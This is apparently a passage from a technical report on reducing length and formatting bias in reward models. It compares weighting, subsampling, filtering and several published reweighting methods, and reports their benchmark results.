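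Experiments with language models have consistently found that resampling trains faster than weighting, but their findings on the final result differ. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained translation models on combinations of language pairs such as English–Czech, with 56 million sentence pairs, and English–Romanian, with 600,000. The gradient's size varied more between batches with weighting (a variance of 2.25) than when they sampled Romanian more often (0.62). Sampling reduced the loss faster, but both methods reached the same validation loss after enough training. In a run that combined Romanian and French, heavy oversampling also caused the model to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

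One remedy in multilingual training is to oversample the rare languages at first and later return to the original proportions. This would be a mistake with preference pairs, because the original proportions contain the length bias and the model would learn it in the second phase. Switching from weighted sampling to weights instead would reduce the repetition without changing the target.

Weighted sampling also helps with the problem of small batches discussed earlier. With weighting, 88% of batches of 64 contain none of the 20 heaviest pairs. With weighted sampling, only 4% contain none, and the average batch contains about three. This makes training smoother, but the dataset still has only 20 such pairs, so the final model depends on them just as much.

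Random draws also waste data when training lasts for a single pass. If a developer draws 10,000 times with replacement from the 10,000 pairs, about 40% of them never appear. It is better to round each weight up or down at random, so that a pair with a weight of 1.25 appears once and has a 25% chance of appearing again. This leaves out only about 14% of the pairs, and the expected loss is the same.

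### When a network can fit every pair

Weights lose their influence over many passes when a network can fit all its training data. In the main experiment behind this finding, Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. After 1,000 passes, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer depended clearly on the weights, even with 5% of the training labels flipped. When Byrd and Lipton instead removed examples of one class, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and weights did not correct the shift.

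The shape of the loss explains why. For a pair that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, and

w · e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − log w).

A weight of 25 therefore has the same effect as subtracting log 25, or 3.2, from the margin. This is a big shift when margins are around 2. But a network that ranks every pair correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging all its margins, and the shift hardly matters once they reach 100.

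For a linear model, training then approaches the max-margin solution, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given overall size of the parameters. That solution depends on which pairs are in the dataset, not on their weights or how often they are sampled, so oversampling and weighted sampling lose their effect just as weighting does. Subsampling can still change the solution because it removes pairs.

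Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, explain why removing pairs can help. A large network can memorise the examples that its general rule gets wrong, but training favours solutions that need less memorisation. Suppose that the longer response is preferred in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and that quality, as far as the model can detect it, predicts the label 80% of the time. A model that relies on length has to memorise 100 pairs, and one that relies on quality has to memorise 200, so training favours length. Subsampling leaves 100 pairs of each kind. The model that relies on length still has to memorise 100, but the one that relies on quality now has to memorise only about 40. Weighting keeps all 1,000 pairs, so the counts stay at 100 and 200.

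If 63% of pairs are aligned, a reward model that relied on length would have to memorise the other 370 pairs out of 1,000, so learning quality would already take less memorisation. The argument for subsampling is therefore strongest when opposed pairs are rare.

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on hair colour in CelebA, the smallest network trained on weighted examples had an error of 25.6% on the worst group. Larger networks did worse, with errors above 60% once they fitted all the training data. With subsampling, larger networks did better. A large one trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, about the same average as the small weighted network.

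*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of training on two image and two text datasets. Its "reweighting" is what this report calls weighted sampling. The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets, first with the best settings and then without early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameters.

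| Training | Best settings | Weak regularisation | Minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 64.1% | 39 |
| Weighted sampling | 78.4% | 66.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 39 |

Subsampling was the only method whose results barely depended on regularisation. With the best settings, it was no better than weighted sampling, partly because the two become similar when training stops early. On CelebA, the best model with weighted sampling stopped training after three passes, which covered only 44% of the majority examples.

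Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, mainly because it is fast and needs little tuning. But on MultiNLI, where negation words appear in only a small share of the examples, group DRO reached 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for subsampling and 69.6% for weighted sampling. They suggest that full balancing was too drastic for such a mild correlation, since subsampling discards most of the data. This matters for formatting because bold type is similarly rare in many preference datasets. A developer who discards pairs to balance it should discard only those in which the two responses differ in bold type.

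Later work mostly confirms and refines these findings. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain mathematically why the effect of weights fades, based on the solutions gradient descent tends to find. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the main image experiment with similar results. It also finds that weights still affect a linear model when no line separates the classes.

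Subsampling also has limits. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, the standard baseline, which retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced subsample, did poorly, as did group DRO.

#### Reward models trained for a single pass

Developers usually stop training reward models long before weights lose their effect. Singhal and colleagues trained theirs for one or two passes over the data, and Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for one. In a single pass, the model computes its loss on each pair before it can memorise that pair, so the weight applies to a loss that is still substantial. Developers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes, but when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned it with the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

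The fading of weights is therefore a weak objection to using them in reward models, and weights have changed the behaviour of reward models trained this way. The objection is stronger when a developer trains for many passes or when the dataset contains near-duplicates. It also applies to heavy oversampling, because a model that is trained on the same pair 49 times in one pass has 48 chances to benefit from having memorised it.

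### Length balancing by subsampling

Singhal and colleagues ran the most direct test of subsampling in reward models. They sorted the pairs in each dataset into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, then discarded pairs until each bin had as many as the bin for the opposite difference. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they randomly removed some of the pairs in which it was longer.

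They also tried two other changes to the data. One kept about half of the pairs, selected based on an earlier reward model's confidence about them. The other added 25% more pairs, in which the rejected response answered a different prompt. Each table cell gives the reward model's accuracy, then the correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
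|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing nearly eliminated the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets. Some loss is inevitable on test pairs with the same bias. On WebGPT, however, accuracy fell by 8.9 points to 52.6%, which is close to chance. The length rule beats chance by only 5.7 points there, so losing the use of length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Bu and colleagues balanced WebGPT in the same way with a different base model and lost only about three points, so balancing does not have to cause a drop this large.

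Discarded data may explain part of the loss in accuracy. Balancing only which response was longer would have kept at most 89% of the pairs in WebGPT, 81% in Stack and 74% in RLCD, and narrow bins discard more. Weights based on which response was longer would have had effective fractions of 99%, 96% and 93%. Singhal and colleagues did not test weights, so their results do not show how much accuracy weighting would have preserved.

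On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the training pairs no longer favoured longer responses. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias is harder to remove on that dataset. One possible reason is that they balanced the training pairs but measured the correlation on new responses from a language model. If the reward model had learned to reward detail, for example, and the longer responses were more detailed, reward would still rise with length. Weights chosen to balance the training pairs in the same way would have the same limitation.

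The results after reinforcement learning were mixed. The team compared each new language model with the one from ordinary training, using a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models.

| Dataset | Mean length before reinforcement learning | Mean length, ordinary | Mean length, balanced | Win rate of balanced against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 148 | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 82 | 44% |

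They reported no result for balanced WebGPT. The Stack result is impressive because the judges preferred responses that were 42% shorter, even though they may favour long answers. On RLCD, the balanced model lost to the ordinary one, although the starting model did even worse, with a win rate of 37%.

Adding mismatched answers was the only change that reduced the correlation with length on every dataset without lowering accuracy. An answer to another prompt can be long and well formatted but useless, so these pairs teach the model to check relevance. They do not make length independent of the label, and correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 remained. After reinforcement learning, the win rates against ordinary training were 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD. The method keeps every original pair, so a developer could combine it with weights.

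### Filtering out formatted responses

Filtering is a more drastic version of subsampling that removes every pair in which either response has the surface feature. Zhang and colleagues tested it on lists and bold type, and their results show two weaknesses.

First, a few leftover pairs can bring the bias back. In the team's experiment with planted lists, adding 0.7% biased pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Adding only 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs, raised it to 71.5%, and adding ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. A filter that misses one formatted pair in a thousand could therefore leave much of the bias in place, if the formatted response is the preferred one in every pair it misses. In the same experiment, removing every pair with bold type still left the model with a slight preference for bold text.

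The second weakness is that much of the data is lost. Zhang and colleagues had to delete 57% of the pairs to remove both features from the full dataset. They compared a model trained on the remaining pairs with an ordinarily trained model and with one that has separate outputs for quality and format, trained to keep the quality score uncorrelated with formatting. The first two columns show how often each model preferred the formatted version of a text, and the others show accuracy on parts of RewardBench, excluding test pairs that formatting could influence.

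| Training | Bold preferred | List preferred | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Separate outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Both methods removed the bias, but deletion lowered accuracy by four to eight points in every category. The researchers attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. The deleted pairs may also have differed from the rest, since answers with lists often respond to prompts that call for several steps or options. Deleting 57% of the pairs at random would have shown how much of the drop came from the dataset's size alone.

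Balancing would have required deleting far fewer pairs. In the public version of UltraFeedback, lists are 6.6 percentage points more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so pairs in which only the chosen response has a list outnumber pairs in which only the rejected response has one by 6.6% of the dataset. Discarding that surplus would make the presence of a list uninformative about which response was chosen, and weighting would achieve the same without discarding anything. Neither method would balance the number of list items or the link between lists and length. Balancing those would require finer bins or a joint propensity model.

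### Length-balanced sampling in recent practice

Developers still use subsampling to reduce length bias. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, train small reward models on separate qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, and use them to find training pairs on which those qualities agree. To keep length from distorting the selection, they divide the pairs into those whose chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one and those whose chosen response is shorter. They then draw the training set with an adjusted share of the first group,

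adjusted share = σ((f₊ − f₋) / τ),

where f₊ and f₋ are the two groups' shares of the data and τ is a setting called the balance temperature. A very high τ gives an even split. With 63% of pairs in the first group, τ = 1 reduces the share to 56.5%, while τ = 0.5 leaves it almost unchanged at 62.7%. Much lower values would make the imbalance worse. Because the method looks only at which response is longer, it can also leave a preference for large gaps in length, like the cruder weights in the earlier example.

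The team adds a length penalty to the loss by subtracting a multiple of the length difference from the reward margin. They subtract the same amount when they use the model, so the penalty may have little effect. A flexible reward model can learn to add the amount back, which leaves the final scores the same as without the penalty. The offset in logit adjustment avoids this problem because the developer applies it only during training.

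## Experiments that reweight preference pairs

No published experiment appears to have trained a reward model with fitted inverse-propensity weights for length, formatting or tone. Researchers have instead based each pair's weight on its effect on benchmark performance, on the reward model's sensitivity to rewritten responses, or on the loss on a validation set.

### Patterning

Patterning, the method that Wang and colleagues applied to reward models in *Patterning in Practice*, needs no list of surface features. It needs test sets that reveal the bias, in this case the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. The method estimates how each training pair affects the loss on each split, then chooses weights that should move those losses in the desired direction:

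1. Train an ordinary reward model on all the pairs.
2. Take many small random steps away from the trained model, staying where the training loss is low, and save 400 nearby models along the way.
3. Compute each saved model's loss on the training pairs and on each split.
4. For each pair and each split, measure how the two losses vary together across the saved models. If the models that fit a pair better also do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
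5. Choose how the loss on each split should change, and solve for the smallest changes in the weights that would produce this.
6. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

The quantity in step 4 is called a susceptibility. It is the negative covariance between the loss on the split and the amount by which the loss on the pair exceeds the average training loss. The final weight of a pair is 1 + α · s, where s is the pair's solution from step 5 and α sets the strength of the reweighting.

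The team used 74,508 pairs from the Skywork collection. In their main experiment, they aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, in the ratio 2 to −1 to −2, with α = 250. They wanted a worse result on Easy because a model that relies on style scores higher there than it would by judging content alone.

The resulting weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% of them were negative. A negative weight would train the model to get a pair wrong, and because the Bradley–Terry loss has no upper limit, the weighted loss could keep falling indefinitely. Patterning therefore swapped the labels of these pairs and used the absolute values of their weights. This reverses the annotators' preferences for those pairs, which inverse-propensity weighting never does. By Kish's formula, the effective sample size is roughly three quarters of the number of pairs.

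The theory behind steps 4 and 5 applies to small changes. At α = 250, it predicts changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves. Wang and colleagues therefore relied on it only for the direction of the weights and tuned the strength by experiment.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The last row uses a finer target, which has a separate loss for each of five kinds of prompt on each split. RewardBench 2 is a separate test of reward models.

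| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Patterning, 15 losses | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, with a standard error of 1.2, and fell by 14.0 points on Easy. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4. The new model relied less on style but was no better at judging content, since its accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Normal, where both responses have the same style.

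A gentler setting, with a target ratio of 4 to −1 to −2 and α = 100, may be a better compromise. Hard rose by 9.2 points, Easy fell by 6.8, and the change on RewardBench 2 was too small to distinguish from zero.

The changes differ widely between kinds of prompt, which the averages don't show. Each cell in the next table gives the change in percentage points on Easy, Normal and Hard, in that order.

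| Kind of prompt | Patterning, 3 losses | Patterning, 15 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0, +1.1, +36.0 | −2.0, +4.5, +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2, +0.7, +0.3 | −2.1, −0.2, +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4, −2.2, +13.7 | −17.2, −1.8, +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3, +0.7, +2.9 | −0.9, −0.6, +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | −44.1, −16.8, +14.2 | −1.7, +1.0, +9.8 |

If style had no influence, accuracy would be about the same on all three splits. The three-loss weights came close to this in chat, with 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard. They changed almost nothing in code, where the model still scored 73.2% on Easy and 29.4% on Hard. A uniform length penalty would probably have affected code as well, so the weights must have done something more specific.

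The three-loss weights have a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in word count. This is the strongest correlation for any surface feature the team measured, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the weights. Correlations with lists and headings nearly vanish among pairs of similar length. The weights therefore act partly against length and hardly at all against formatting, although RM-Bench varies both.

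### Long answers that beat short refusals

Accuracy fell most on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a full answer should score higher than a refusal. On the Easy split, it fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to chance.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. More than a quarter of them had negative weights, which swapped their labels, so the new model was trained to prefer the refusal in nearly 600 pairs. Pairs in which a refusal was originally preferred to another kind of response kept an average weight of 0.96.

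Length explains about 60% of the reduction. Other pairs whose chosen response was more than twice as long as the rejected one had an average weight of 0.56. The rest was specific to refusals.

To test the diagnosis, the team set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again.

| Harmless requests that sound alarming | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |
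| Patterning, 3 losses | 52.2% | 75.4% | 89.1% |
| Patterning, 3 losses, with weights restored | 83.0% | 87.7% | 92.8% |

Restoring the weights recovered about two thirds of the loss. Other results did not get worse, as the gain on Hard across all prompts was 14.6 points and the loss on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4. Suppressing these pairs had therefore not helped remove the bias.

This is a real example of world B. A useful answer to a harmless question is longer than a one-line refusal, so length correlates with quality for a good reason. Propensity weights based on length alone would also reduce the influence of these pairs, but the damage should be smaller, because an aligned pair's weight cannot fall below ½ before normalisation and weighting does not swap any labels. A developer could also leave safety prompts unweighted.

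The 15-loss version avoided the collapse because its target covered these prompts separately. However, it swapped the labels of 18.1% of all pairs, and its loss on RewardBench 2 was three times as large.

### A baseline that weights by length alone

Weighting by length alone is much cheaper than computing susceptibilities, so Wang and colleagues tested whether it would work as well. Let ζ be the difference in word count, chosen minus rejected, standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset. For pairs with ζ between −1 and 1, the weight was

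w = 0.966 − 2.47 · ζ.

All other pairs kept a weight of 1. The table compares a single run of each method.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning, 3 losses | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights raised accuracy on Hard by 30 points but lowered it on Easy by 41, so the model went from favouring long responses to favouring short ones. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points.

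These weights fall steeply, from 3.4 at ζ = −1 to zero at ζ = 0.39 and −1.5 at ζ = 1, so the team's rule for negative weights would swap the labels of many moderately aligned pairs. The slope of 2.47 is the standard deviation of the patterning weights divided by their correlation with length. Multiplying the two instead gives 0.13, the slope that best describes how the patterning weights vary with length. The baseline was therefore about 19 times as steep as the trend it was meant to imitate.

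Unlike this baseline, a fitted propensity would set the strength of the correction from the data, keep every weight positive, and usually correct most at the largest gaps, where the baseline makes no correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different slope might give a stable compromise, but they did not search for one.

It might, judging by their own results. A developer could choose a model at random for each test question, using the length-only model a third of the time and the ordinary model otherwise. This mixture would average 74.0% on Easy, the same as patterning, with 51.9% on Hard and 70.9% on RewardBench 2. Patterning would beat it by only 2.4 points on Hard and 1.6 on RewardBench 2. A model trained with moderate length weights would probably do at least as well as such a crude mixture, although the estimate rests on one run of each model.

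### Transfer, cost and the choice of test

Computing the susceptibilities for Gemma 2 9B took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and every new target requires another full training run, whereas a logistic regression on length differences takes seconds. To avoid repeating the computation for each model, the team reused the pair weights from Gemma 2 9B to train other models on the same pairs.

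| Model | Hard, ordinary | Hard, weighted | Change on Easy | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 56.6% | −14.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% | −2.1 | −0.6 |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models but had little effect on Llama, where the gain of 2.8 points had a standard error of 1.6. Wang and colleagues think the transfer within the Gemma family suggests that the weights capture something about the data itself. But Llama was trained on the same pairs, so the weights may partly reflect how Gemma models learn from them.

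These experiments use RM-Bench's losses to determine the weights and its accuracies to measure the result. The team also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and the strength, so neither benchmark is truly held out. With three losses, the weights can vary in only three independent ways, which limits the risk of fitting individual test questions. The weights could still adapt to the style of GPT-4o's rewrites, which make up much of RM-Bench. A test with responses from other models and people would show whether they did.

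### Weights that change during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces a pair's weight when the reward model's preference depends on style. Before training, fixed rules produce several rewrites of each chosen response. The rules remove Markdown, cut repetition, tone down confident or flattering phrases, and shorten responses that are much longer than the rejected ones. Rewrites of mathematics and code must keep every number.

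During training, the current reward model scores the rewrites as well as the original pair. The sensitivity s is the average absolute change in the reward margin, plus a penalty for each rewrite that would make the chosen response lose. The weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the original margin is 0.8 and two rewrites reduce it to 0.5 and 0.3. The average change is 0.4, so the pair gets a weight of 0.6. The team used the rewrites only to set the weights. When they also trained on them as extra preference pairs, the results were slightly worse.

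These weights probably make style less dependent on the label, although they were not designed to make the two independent. The rules can change a lot in a long, heavily formatted chosen response, so aligned pairs tend to lose weight. A short, plain chosen response leaves little to rewrite, and a pair without a valid rewrite keeps a weight of 1.

The team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences.

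| Model and training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 69.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% | 68.0% |

Unlike patterning, DynaCF improved accuracy on Hard without lowering it on Easy, and accuracy on Normal rose too. This suggests that the models learned to judge content better as well as to rely less on style. Scoring the rewrites added only about 12% overhead to training. The models still strongly favor style, with accuracy 36 to 41 points lower on Hard than on Easy.

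Liu and colleagues report no error bars. In the patterning experiments, Hard accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.5 points across seeds. If DynaCF varies by a similar amount, the 8.7-point gain on the smaller model is much larger than chance would explain, but the 4.6-point gain on the larger one is less certain.

The timing of the scores mattered a great deal on the 4B model.

| When DynaCF computes the scores | Hard | Overall |
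|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly, at the lowest frequency tested | 44.1% | 70.6% |
| Throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

A reward model has not learned any preferences before training, so its sensitivity to style at that point is mostly noise. Weights based on that noise were worse than no weights, which also shows that lowering weights helps only if the right pairs lose influence. This result does not count against computing propensity weights in advance, because those come from the labels and the measured features rather than from an untrained model.

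DynaCF's main weakness is the quality of its rewrites. For ordinary text, a rewrite only has to share 55% of its tokens with the original, so some rewrites may lose useful content. Losing that content should change the margin, and DynaCF would then mistake a sound preference for a stylistic one. It also never rewrites rejected responses, so it cannot detect a margin that depends on their style.

### Weights learned from a validation set

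*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights data to reduce the effect of wrong labels rather than the effect of style. The initial weight is exp(u − γq), where u measures how much the model's prediction varies when units are switched off at random, q measures how far the prediction is from the label, and γ balances the two. The weight is therefore lower when the model confidently disagrees with the label. Training then alternates between updating the reward model on the weighted data and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on a validation set.

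To save computation, DORM gives one weight to each source dataset instead of each pair, so it cannot change the balance of aligned and opposed pairs within a dataset. A 12-billion-parameter reward model trained on 50,000 examples from five datasets scored 90.5% on the first version of RewardBench. In an ablation with a smaller validation set, DORM reached 90.2%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training on the same data. The team did not test on RM-Bench or measure length bias.

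OffsetBias, one of the five datasets, was built to counteract biases in automated judges, and many of its rejected responses are longer or more formatted than the chosen ones. During training, DORM reduced the dataset's weight from 0.16 to 0.06, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of noisy data. In the patterning experiment, its average weight was 1.05, above the overall average of 0.97.

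The likely reason is that the two methods optimise for different things. Patterning aimed to improve accuracy on pairs where style favours the wrong answer. DORM's validation set came from the same five sources as its training data, so a model could lower the validation loss by using whatever stylistic cues those sources share. A developer who learns weights from validation data therefore needs to remove the bias from that data first.

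### Comparison with other remedies

SteerRM, a method from Sun and colleagues, leaves both the data and the trained model unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team compared these features on 500 pairs of texts with the same words, one in Markdown and one plain, and picked the ten that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. SteerRM sets those ten to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

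The table compares changes in accuracy, in percentage points. The SteerRM row shows its best result among six reward models. Its average gain on Hard was 7.3 points.

| Method and model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, 3 losses, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Patterning, 15 losses, Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 | +4.1 |
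| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| SteerRM, Tulu 3 8B | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

SteerRM achieves about the same balance of gains and losses as 15-loss patterning, without any training. With features selected using RM-Bench examples, which is closer to how patterning works, its best gain on Hard was 13.2 points. However, SteerRM requires a sparse autoencoder that suits the reward model, and these exist for only some model families. The models and training data differ from row to row, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods.

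Better data has produced much larger gains. Wang and colleagues reproduce the published scores of the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million curated pairs, about 350 times as many as in the patterning experiments. The version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. A variant trained on the full pool of 40 million pairs scored 93.5% on Hard.

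Even the smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 54.8% on Hard and 90.3% on Easy. Gemma 2 9B with three-loss patterning scored only slightly higher on Hard and much lower on Easy. Model size matters far less when the data stay the same. With ordinary training on the older Skywork pairs, increasing model size from 2 to 27 billion parameters raised Hard accuracy by less than three points.

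These scores don't show how much of the gain came from curation and how much from the number of pairs. A high Hard score also doesn't guarantee that a model is unbiased, since Fein and colleagues found that models from this series, among others, did worse on verbose correct solutions. Developers could also weight curated data, but no one has reported whether this helps.

### Effects on the language model

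There is little evidence on how such weights affect a language model trained with the resulting rewards. Neither the patterning nor the DynaCF experiments included this training step. Singhal and colleagues did include it, but they balanced length by discarding pairs rather than weighting them.

Zhang and colleagues used their DORM reward model to label 40,000 pairs of responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them with DPO. The Mistral model's responses won 61.2% of comparisons against those of a model trained on labels from an ordinary reward model. The judge was a third reward model, which could have had its own length bias, and the team did not report response lengths.

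Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, came closest to testing length weights. They applied the weights directly to DPO, so their experiments involve no separate reward model. Each pair's weight is

w = σ(λ · (length of rejected − length of chosen)).

With λ = 0.01 and lengths in tokens, a pair gets a weight of 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. These are exactly the overlap weights for a dataset in which each extra token raises the log-odds of the longer response winning by 0.01. The team varied the strength of the weighting by raising the weights to a power between 0.2 and 0.8, which corresponds to a rise in log-odds of between 0.002 and 0.008 per token. If those rates were right, a response that was 100 tokens longer would win between 55% and 69% of the time.

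Xu and colleagues set λ by hand without estimating the slope in their data, so it is unclear which strength, if any, balances the labels. At every strength they tried with a Mistral model, the responses were more than 20% shorter than those from ordinary DPO. At moderate strengths, the model also had a higher length-controlled win rate, which adjusts a judge's verdicts for length.

The full method multiplies the length weight by a second one, which favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The table shows how the method's results depended on λ with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The win rates are against GPT-4.

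| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Length compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 11.2% | |
| λ = 0.005 | 11.2% | −2% |
| λ = 0.01 | 12.9% | −11% |
| λ = 0.025 | 9.8% | −29% |
| λ = 0.05 | 1.7% | −88% |

The best length weight helped slightly, but one five times as strong ruined the model. An untuned weight can therefore be risky, which is a good reason to estimate the slope from the labels.

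Another of the team's experiments supports correcting the data. They trained the same small model with DPO on a dataset whose chosen responses were mostly shorter than the rejected ones, then trained it again with all the labels swapped. The average response length started at 254 and shifted by 112 in one direction and 115 in the other. The length bias in the preference pairs, rather than DPO itself, therefore seems to have caused nearly all of the change.
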